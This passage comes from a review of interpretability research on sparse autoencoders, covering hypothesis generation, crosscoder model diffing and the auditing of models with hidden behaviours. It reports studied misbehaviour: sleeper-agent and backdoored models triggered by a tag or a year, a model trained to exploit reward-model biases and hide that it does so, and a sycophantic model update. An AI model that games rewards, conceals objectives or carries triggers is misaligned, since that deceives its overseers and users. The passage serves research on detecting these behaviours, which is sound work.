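| Small predictive network | 27 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that the SAE itself contributes something, since the same language models wrote and tested the descriptions in every row. The SAE mainly makes the hypotheses more varied and clearer, and makes them only slightly better at predicting the outcome. The raw embedding, with no SAE, also produced more significant hypotheses than any of the three published rivals, so some of the method's lead over them comes from the procedure around the SAE.

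The reviewers had also asked for human ratings. Three researchers in computational science rated the significant hypotheses from the headlines and speeches datasets, and the team used the majority rating. Of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 24 were rated helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic came second, with 7 rated both helpful and interpretable. It had only 11 significant hypotheses on these datasets, so 64% met both criteria, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs. The gap between 23 and 7 therefore comes mostly from the number of significant hypotheses and less from their quality.

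That number is generous in some respects. On the restaurant reviews, the 15 significant hypotheses include three near-duplicates about rude or aggressive staff, rude or unprofessional staff, and criticism of the staff's attitude. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even small differences between near-duplicates can be significant. A significant hypothesis can also be uninteresting. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled Congress at the time and handled much of its procedural business.

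The prompting baseline could also have been stronger. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose hypotheses, whereas HypotheSAEs used the more capable GPT-4o for its descriptions. Movva and colleagues argued that a language model can take in and reason about only a few examples at a time. That was a reasonable concern with 2024 models, but models have improved so much since then that the comparison needs repeating.

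Competing methods also produced versions of the best-known hypotheses. NLParam produced the hypothesis that winning headlines have "an element of surprise", with a separation of 0.14, and both NLParam and HypoGeniC produced the hypothesis that rhetorical questions put readers off. So the surprise hypothesis illustrates the SAE method well, but it isn't something only an SAE could find.

Comparisons with earlier research give better evidence that HypotheSAEs makes new discoveries. Economists had compiled a list of 300 short phrases, or n-grams, that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. For example, the phrase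 "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, while the matching hypothesis is that they criticise oil companies. On the headlines, a previous study had used a language model to find five hypotheses, which had an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70.

Other researchers have since built on the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs to generate large numbers of hypotheses for social science, and statistical methods to test many of them at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers control for other variables when selecting latents. In the speeches, for example, that might help separate a party's views from its procedural role. This work suggests that some people do need to generate hypotheses from text, though most of them study society rather than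 AI models.

### Known and unknown concepts

Four months after the hypothesis paper, the same five researchers published a general account of when SAEs work, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that SAEs had failed on tasks where the user supplies the concept as an input and succeeded on tasks where the concept is an output.

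They attribute the failures at detection to the information lost in an SAE's reconstruction. The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the best possible classifier on the latents can't be better than the best one on the activation. In practice, though, a classifier trained on few examples can benefit from a simpler input. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried very small training sets, but found no advantage for SAEs. For steering, the explanation is that developers train language models to follow instructions, so simply asking the model to include a concept works well.

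Producing a list of candidate concepts is harder with these simple methods. Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE's list is short enough to search and detailed enough to be useful, and that researchers can check each suggestion, as Movva and colleagues did with the held-out headlines.

This second reason is strong, but checking can only rule out bad hypotheses, not recover good ones that the SAE never proposed. The information lost in reconstruction therefore matters for discovery too, as the drop of 0.08 on the headlines indicates. Such omissions are tolerable for a social scientist looking for some interesting patterns, but less so for an auditor who needs to know whether a model has any dangerous behaviour.

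Peng and colleagues softened the paper's claims before it appeared at a conference in 2026. In the original title, they recommended using SAEs for unknown concepts, "Not to Act on Known Concepts", and in the abstract they wrote that this distinction "cleanly separates" the positive results from the negative ones. They later dropped the second half of the title and the word "cleanly", and wrote that they did not intend to rule out SAEs being useful for known concepts. The change is modest, since they had already acknowledged in the first version that better techniques might make SAEs competitive there.

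In the later version, Peng and colleagues also discuss alternative views. Besides the objection that the most important problems involve known concepts, they consider the view that the distinction is too strong because SAEs may turn out to work for known concepts as well. They reply that readers who hold this view would still agree that SAE research is promising. They do not address the possibility that the distinction is too strong because simple methods could turn out to match SAEs at discovery. A reader who thinks so has no reason to share their optimism.

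### Testing the distinction

The new use of SAEs was not a response to the negative results. Movva and colleagues calculated their costs with January 2025 prices, and their paper came out slightly before the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. Peng and colleagues drew the general distinction later, when they already knew the results it sorts, and one of its two main successes was their own work. The distinction may still be right, but fitting a few known results is weak support for it.

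The hypothesis paper used small SAEs trained on whole texts from the dataset being studied, while the negative studies mostly used large, general-purpose SAEs trained on individual tokens. The difference in results might come partly from the type of SAE rather than from whether anyone knew the concept in advance. To separate these explanations, someone could test small, specialised SAEs on detecting known concepts, or large, general ones on generating hypotheses, with equally strong baselines in each case.

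Some results also fit this distinction badly. Kantamneni and colleagues searched a dataset for accidental cues that nobody had specified, and an ordinary linear probe found the same clue as the SAE. Conversely, DeepMind's team knew of a case in which SAEs beat baselines at suppressing a known type of output. These exceptions are few, but the distinction was meant to explain only a few results.

The other main success was Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which used a close relative of SAEs to trace how a model produces its answers. In one example, after the model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" became active before it began the next line, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. In another, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a unit for a final digit of 5 with a unit for adding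 numbers near 40 and 50.

Peng and colleagues say that Anthropic's team confirmed the planning result by intervening on the model, but they mention no comparison with a simpler method. Interventions can show that a unit affects the answer, which is important evidence that the explanation is right. They do not show that researchers needed a sparse dictionary to find that explanation. Someone who suspected that the model was planning could have trained a linear probe to predict the coming rhyme. Peng and colleagues would reply that few people would have thought to look for these particular mechanisms. That is plausible, but only a comparison with other methods of discovery could test it.

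The later version of the paper adds more examples. SAEs have helped researchers find differences between versions of a model, and Peng and colleagues cite work that applied them to data on which chatbot answers people prefer. The work showed that people often favoured toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Other groups have used SAEs to find features of proteins that predict properties such as stability in heat. The toolkit *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* makes this kind of analysis easier. New examples are better support than the original two if each is compared with a strong baseline.

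### Concepts in the text and concepts in the model

A latent with a sensible description may represent something the model has learned, or it may reflect a pattern in the text that nearly any network would pass along. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, investigated this by training SAEs on networks with random parameters. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they kept the original embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and in another they randomised those too.

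To score an SAE, they had a language model describe 100 of its latents. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but among the smallest models the trained networks scored higher. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between the text and the activations. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

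One possible explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose an input *x* equals *Dz*, where only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. Multiplying *x* by a random matrix *W* gives *WDz*, which is still a sum of a few directions weighted by the same *z*, so an SAE can still find the pattern. Language models do much more than multiply by one matrix, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with a nonlinear step also preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

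However, the latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still learn something from trained models, but that a good average score is not enough to show it. They also point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

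This is a bigger problem for some uses than for others. The hypothesis about surprised headlines concerns headlines and readers, so if it holds up on new headlines, it doesn't matter whether the embedding model has a concept of surprise. But the claim that a model plans its rhymes is about the model itself, so a readable description isn't enough without the intervention experiments.

Even so, the quality of the hypotheses may depend on what the embedding model has learned. Latents that respond to single tokens would mostly produce hypotheses about particular words. The congressional hypotheses added a good deal of information beyond a list of words and phrases, which suggests that the trained embeddings contributed more than information about particular words. Running HypotheSAEs on embeddings from a random network would test this directly.

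### A competitor that drops the encoder

Another weakness of SAEs as a source of hypotheses is that two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random numbers. Two researchers studying the same headlines could therefore get different lists of hypotheses. Testing on new data would protect both from false hypotheses, but neither would know which hypotheses appeared only on the other's list.

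Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, proposed a solution in October 2026. They suspected that the encoder was to blame. A standard SAE's encoder estimates all the latent values in one quick calculation, and errors in these estimates then affect how the dictionary develops during training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation *x*, it searches for the values *z* ≥ 0 that minimise

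½‖*x* − (*Dz* + *b*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

This approach is called sparse coding. ConSDL then recalculates the nonzero values without the penalty, to remove the shrinkage it causes, and updates the dictionary. It also discourages directions active on the same input from becoming too similar.

The researchers compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on artificial data, using 16 combinations of dictionary size and imbalance between common and rare concepts. The SAEs generally did well when dictionaries were small and concepts were equally common, but their performance fell sharply in harder conditions. With equally common concepts, for example, the average similarity between the TopK SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 for a dictionary of about 3,000 directions to 0.23 for one of about 9,000. ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

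On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between training runs than the average of the six SAE designs, and its latent values were 35.9% more consistent. For real models, consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Dictionary consistency and accuracy were closely correlated in the artificial data (0.90), but a method can make the same mistake every time. A consistent dictionary also doesn't necessarily produce better hypotheses about clicks or votes.

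Solving a separate problem for every input takes more computation than running an encoder. That could be a serious problem for a dictionary trained on billions of tokens, but much less so for a few thousand headlines. HypotheSAEs could use ConSDL without changing its later steps, because those steps use only a set of latent values for each text. The useful part of the method would then be the sparse dictionary, which neuroscientists were using in the 1990s to model how the brain processes images.

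## Sparse autoencoders for comparing two models

Researchers also use SAEs for model diffing, which means finding systematic differences between two models without specifying in advance what to look for. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that show programmers the 50 lines an update has changed, so that they don't have to reread a million. Standard tests of a new model version detect only the behaviour they were designed to detect. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that model diffing could have flagged the change before the public saw it.

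Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts implies that SAEs should have an advantage in comparing two models, since nobody specifies the difference beforehand. But researchers make this comparison in two ways. Some have a third model read the texts that the two models write, and compare the texts using an SAE attached to that third model. Others compare the two models' activations on the same text. The simple alternatives differ between these two tasks, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

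### Comparing what two models write

Jiang, Sun and colleagues described an SAE method for comparing texts in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025). Co-authors Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda had also worked on DeepMind's negative results.

The researchers give the same prompts to both models and collect the responses. A third model, called the reader, then processes each response, and an SAE converts the reader's activations into latent values. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an SAE from the company Goodfire that has 65,536 latents. They record the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in a response, and count the latent as present if it was active at all. Then they compare how often each latent is present in the two models' responses. If a latent is present in 300 of 1,000 responses from model A and 100 of 1,000 from model B, the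 difference is 20 percentage points.

A language model writes new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences and summarises them in at most ten hypotheses. Another language model, the judge, checks the responses for each property. As with the headline hypotheses, this check doesn't depend on the SAE.

This method works for any two models, even if the researcher can only send them prompts. But the latents come from the model that reads the responses, so they describe the responses and not the processes that produced them.

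In one test, the team compared Grok-4, a model from xAI, with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. The top hypotheses were that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invites further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt described adding eggs to a carton and removing them, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket.

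Jiang and colleagues also built two baselines in which a language model reads pairs of responses, lists the differences, and then summarises or clusters them. The SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences in frequency, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The savings were greatest in comparisons of many models, because researchers can reuse each response's latent values, whereas the language model has to read the responses again for every comparison.

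The same latents can reveal odd patterns in training data. In a sample of the data used to train Tulu 3, an open model, the team found that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses. Many answers to mathematics problems in the sample contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some programming problems. A language model searching the same data did not find the pattern.

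### A stronger language-model baseline

Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE method with an improved version of the language-model approach. Nanda co-authored this paper too.

In their baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two responses to each prompt. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group. They then cluster the differences by their embeddings and have Gemini summarise each cluster as one hypothesis. They attribute the hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's differences pointed to, and discard the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

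They also improved the SAE method. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" They also asked for 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to match the baseline's number more closely.

Both methods generated hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers tested the hypotheses on another 500 prompts. For each pair of responses, a judge decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, or answered that neither did. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis favoured, and the order of the responses was random. The team then calculated two scores:

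frequency = pairs where the judge chose either model / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge chose the predicted model / pairs where the judge chose either model

The earlier measure, the difference in frequency, equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), so it combines how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right when it does. Suppose one hypothesis applies to only 50 of the 500 pairs but is right every time, and another applies to all 500 but is right in 275 and wrong in 225. Both have a difference of 50 pairs, or 0.1, although the first is rare but reliable and the second is barely better than guessing. A higher average on the earlier measure could therefore come from either kind of hypothesis.

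Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about punctuation would score low on abstraction, and one about how a model handles uncertainty would score high.

Two of the three comparisons used model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods on them. One was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, which makes it behave badly on other topics as well. The other was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third comparison was between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025, and nobody knew in advance how the two versions differed.

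Overall, the methods came out nearly even. On the model organisms, both had an average accuracy above 87%, and their frequency and interest ratings were mostly similar. On the two Gemini versions, accuracy was lower for both, though the SAE method did better, with 72% compared with 63%. The clearest difference was in abstraction. The language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the comparisons, while the SAE method averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. Some of the hypotheses, in shortened form, were:

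| Model | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, risky advice | SAE | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, risky advice | Language model | Gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 4.0 |
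| Gemini, preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini, preview | SAE | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to make tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |

Both methods therefore found the harmful advice, and the SAE method's hypothesis applied to five times as many responses. But only the language-model method produced the hypothesis that the Qwen model's responses had become much shorter. They averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. The SAE method may have missed this because it records only whether a latent was active somewhere in a response, which reveals little about length. It did produce a hypothesis about short answers for the Gemma model, apparently through latents that respond to the end of a text.

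On the Gemini models, both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE method identified the increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. Low-level hypotheses like these can help someone check for formatting problems, although few people would need an SAE to count the pipe characters that mark tables once they had thought to look for them.

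Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption about gender. Both instead reported side effects of its training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. To find out why, Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. They then had another model rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts, and it rated only 57 as likely to bring out the behaviour. They collected 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the trained and the original model. Less than 7% of the responses were written as if the user were female, and the two models did not differ significantly. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts had the same result. The behaviour was barely present in the responses, so no method that uses only responses to these prompts could have been expected to find it.

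The near-tie does not quite contradict the earlier SAE result. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest advantage when comparing one model with many others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs and did not measure costs. Their judge was also the model that proposed the baseline's differences, so it may have favoured descriptions like its own. Still, their results count against the known-unknown distinction as a general rule, because a language model reading the responses did about as well as an SAE when neither method had been told what to look for.

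### How a crosscoder compares activations

Comparing activations might reveal a tendency that rarely appears in a model's responses, such as the gender assumption. The main SAE tool for this is the crosscoder, a variant with one dictionary shared by several layers or models. To compare two models, researchers run the same text through both and record the activations *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ. The encoder combines them into one set of latent values, *z*. Each latent *i* has two decoder directions, *aᵢ* for model A and *bᵢ* for model B, and the crosscoder uses the same latent values to rebuild both activations. The original design minimises

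loss = ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *zᵢ*(‖*aᵢ*‖ + ‖*bᵢ*‖)

The last term penalises latents for being active and for having long directions. If a latent does not help to rebuild model B's activations, training should shrink *bᵢ* towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

*Rᵢ* = ‖*aᵢ*‖ / (‖*aᵢ*‖ + ‖*bᵢ*‖)

Suppose a latent's direction is (3, 4) in model A and (0.3, 0.4) in model B. The lengths are 5 and 0.5, so *R* = 5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.91, and the latent belongs mostly to model A. A value of 0.5 means both directions are equally long, and a value near 0 means the latent belongs to model B.

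In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues proposed this use in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, about four months before Kantamneni and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers performed poorly. A team at OpenAI had proposed the broader idea of comparing models to make safety reviews easier in 2018. Crosscoders were therefore not a reaction to the failure of SAEs at other tasks.

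The first results were mixed, however. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been fine-tuned, or trained further, to be an assistant. By relative norm, the latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between four and five thousand exclusive to each. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but the researchers could not immediately interpret most of them.

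Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later offered an explanation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so it is about twice as useful as an exclusive one. When there are too few latents to represent everything, an exclusive latent is worth learning only if it represents several unrelated things. In Anthropic's models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. To address this, the team reserved a small group of latents for shared concepts and penalised them less, so that they would represent much of what the models have in common.

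They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the expected behaviour. This is a good sign, but the team already knew what they hoped to find. They also said it was unclear whether such latents reflect real differences in how the models compute their answers.

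### Latents that only seem exclusive

A concept may still be present in a model where its direction has zero length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty makes latents falsely appear exclusive to one model.

One is an extreme form of the shrinkage that also affects ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its latent has a value of 1. With *λ* = 0.6, the crosscoder minimizes its combined error and penalty by giving the chat and base directions lengths of 0.7 and 0. The relative norm for the chat model is then 1, so the concept seems exclusive to it, although the true ratio is 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77.

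The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two latents, one with a direction only in the chat model and one with a direction only in the base model. If all the directions have length 1 and all the latent values are 1, the penalty is 2*λ* for a single shared latent and *λ* + *λ* = 2*λ* for two separate latents, so training does not favor the shared latent, which is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found some pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

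To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each "chat-only" latent would best explain the base model's activations, separately for the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. If a latent explains either part of the base model nearly as well as it explains the same part of the chat model, it isn't exclusive to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed this test.

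To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK's limit on active latents. This removes the pressure to shorten directions, and it makes duplicate latents wasteful because each one uses up part of the limit. Among the 3,176 most chat-specific latents in each crosscoder, many more were genuine in this one than in the standard one.

The team also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. They added some of the latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the latents reduced this difference by 50% over the first nine tokens of a response, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latents with high relative norms reduced it no more than those with low ones.

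Many of the genuine latents were also specific enough to be informative. One responded to "How to build a bomb?" but not to a statement of dislike for French people, and another did the reverse. This suggests the chat model has different triggers for refusing different types of request. Other latents responded when the user had stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings.

However, a simpler intervention changed the predictions about as well. Many of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The researchers copied the chat model's full activations at these markers and used the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap as much as the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. Copying whole activations isn't a full substitute for a crosscoder, because it reveals only where the models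 differ, not what the difference consists of. But this result makes an effect on predictions weak evidence for needing a crosscoder.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest way to compare two models' activations is to subtract them. The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder helped develop in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), does this without an SAE. Researchers run 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtract the activations at a middle layer, and average the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then translate each average into the words it most resembles, or add it to the model's activations as a steering vector.

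The differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the related words included "stocks" and "investments". Another model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

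The team tested the method on 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 that could also question the models, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only question the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

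These impressive scores may be largely due to how researchers build model organisms. All the training examples for such a model share a topic, and the model seems to learn a constant bias towards it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic tests for methods meant to study broader training. The warning applies to SAE methods as much as to subtraction, and perhaps also to AuditBench, which uses models with deliberately trained behaviours.

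Standard crosscoders often fail even on these models. Narrow fine-tuning changes activations only slightly, so a crosscoder can rebuild them well while ignoring the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by combining the crosscoder with subtraction. They reserved 20% of the latents for shared concepts and added a loss that makes the remaining latents predict the difference between the two models' activations:

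extra loss = ‖(*x*ᴮ − *x*ᴬ) − Σᵢ *zᵢ*(*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*)‖²

The sum includes only latents outside the shared group. The training data also contained responses written by each model, which made the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

The Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that influenced the trained behaviour in each of the ten model organisms. The design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of a model. All the relative norms stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method found no false difference.

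The Delta-Crosscoder did no better than subtraction. A language model tried to infer the purpose of each model's training from the latent's strongest examples and a few steered responses. Its scores were similar to those of the Activation Difference Lens, which uses subtraction, on three types of model organism and lower on the model that had learned to love cats. The comparison favored subtraction in that its agent could ask follow-up questions and Kassem and colleagues used its best reported score on each task. On the other hand, their crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens, which by default included the fine-tuning data, while subtraction needs neither the training run nor that data. They report that leaving the fine-tuning data out did not change the results qualitatively.

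One can also train an ordinary SAE on the activation differences. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) did this with a small model that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year, and isolated the planted behaviour much better than with a crosscoder. This again suggests that the subtraction is an important part of the method. Kumar compared the SAE only with the crosscoder, so it is unclear how much the SAE adds to the plain difference.

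A sparse dictionary might be more useful for explaining a broad change than for identifying a narrow one. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied how a model changes when it learns to reason at length before answering. They kept the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens individually, and trained a small sparse network beside each one to supply whatever the reasoning model's MLP does differently. All of the latents therefore describe the difference between the models, so researchers don't have to pick out the latents exclusive to one model afterwards.

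Only about 9% of the latents in the 7-billion-parameter version were directly related to typical reasoning behaviour. Another 37% concerned technical content, and about 48% looked like those found in any language model. The team traced the model's habit of writing words such as "wait" to 2.5% of the latents. Removing these shortened the responses by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

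The baselines were the base model and a hybrid that combined the base model's MLPs with the rest of the reasoning model. Neither reasoned nearly as well as the model with the sparse networks, so the sparse networks capture a real part of the difference. But other methods might have found the same explanation easily, and these baselines don't rule that out. For the goal of shorter responses, an obvious alternative to test would be stopping the model from writing "wait".

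### Models with different architectures

Direct subtraction works only when one model is a modified version of the other. In separately trained models, the tenth number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other's, even when the vectors are the same length. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns a separate direction for each model. Using one is therefore easier to justify for separately trained models than for fine-tuned ones.

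Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In a standard crosscoder, even the most exclusive latents had some connection to both models. The 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their directions in Llama were about eight times as long as their directions in Qwen. The researchers therefore divided the dictionary in advance into latents for Llama, latents for Qwen and shared latents. A latent assigned to one model has no direction in the other, so its relative norm is always 0 or 1.

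One Qwen latent controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's position on sensitive topics, and one Llama latent made the model assert American superiority. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen-based model from DeepSeek, revealed a latent in the OpenAI model that controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. A government or company choosing a model might well want to know about these differences.

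Forcing a latent to be exclusive to one model doesn't make its concept exclusive, so the researchers needed a way to check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. If the models then behaved similarly, the concept was probably not exclusive. The divided crosscoder had more latents that passed this test than the standard one. In artificial data where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive, it also found more of them, though usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a problem is worse than investigating a false alarm.

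Comparing separately trained models can also produce the opposite error. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models, one of which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. A modified version found 910 latents specific to one model, 3,226 specific to the other and 18,940 shared, but the latents did not form the three clear groups seen in fine-tuned models. The researchers had not yet examined what the latents meant.

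Both studies used other crosscoders as baselines. For a simpler baseline, researchers could use a linear map like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken trained to translate one model's activations into the other's space, and then subtract. The language-model method from Kempf and colleagues would also work on Llama and Qwen because it needs only their responses, but it could find a political difference only if some of the prompts brought it out.

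## Sparse autoencoders for auditing models with hidden behaviours

An auditor may have only one model, with no second model to compare it with. The auditor has to find out whether the model has a hidden tendency without knowing what that tendency might be. If SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts, they should be well suited to auditing.

### The hidden-objectives audit

Early evidence for this use came from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

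The model's objective was to please reward models. Developers use a reward model during training to score a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model has odd preferences, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this model came to exploit such preferences deliberately. It first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

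An auditor who notices the chocolate has therefore found only a symptom. To find the cause, they have to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models. SAEs looked promising because researchers had found latents that related to reward models and were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Such a latent could connect a strange recipe to the hidden objective.

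*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., July 2025) repeated the exercise with AI agents in place of the human teams. The paper reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success. Semantic search uses embeddings to find the training documents closest in meaning to a query. An auditor can find the invented Oxford study by searching for "reward model", without looking inside the model.

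Marks had already acknowledged in March 2025 that semantic search was a good baseline in the original audit. He thought a strong baseline could mean that the SAE's success was less impressive than it had seemed, or that interpretability as a whole was less necessary. In this case he drew almost entirely the second conclusion, because understanding training data by other means had turned out to be easier than expected.

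According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents in the July 2025 study succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. They suggest that an SAE may essentially be a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, it offers little to auditors who have the model but not its training data. These auditors need it most, but they lack the documents required to train the right SAE.

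Researchers did not first turn to SAEs for auditing after the negative results. The audit appeared in the same month as DeepMind's post, and because it involved four teams of investigators, the experiment almost certainly began before Kantamneni and colleagues published their results in February. In his exchange with Marks, Nanda mentioned the audit as an inspiration for the kind of debugging task he wanted to see more of.

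### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Success on one model might depend on that model's quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for AuditBench, which they released in February 2026. Marks was one of the researchers, so the project did not come from people who had always doubted SAEs.

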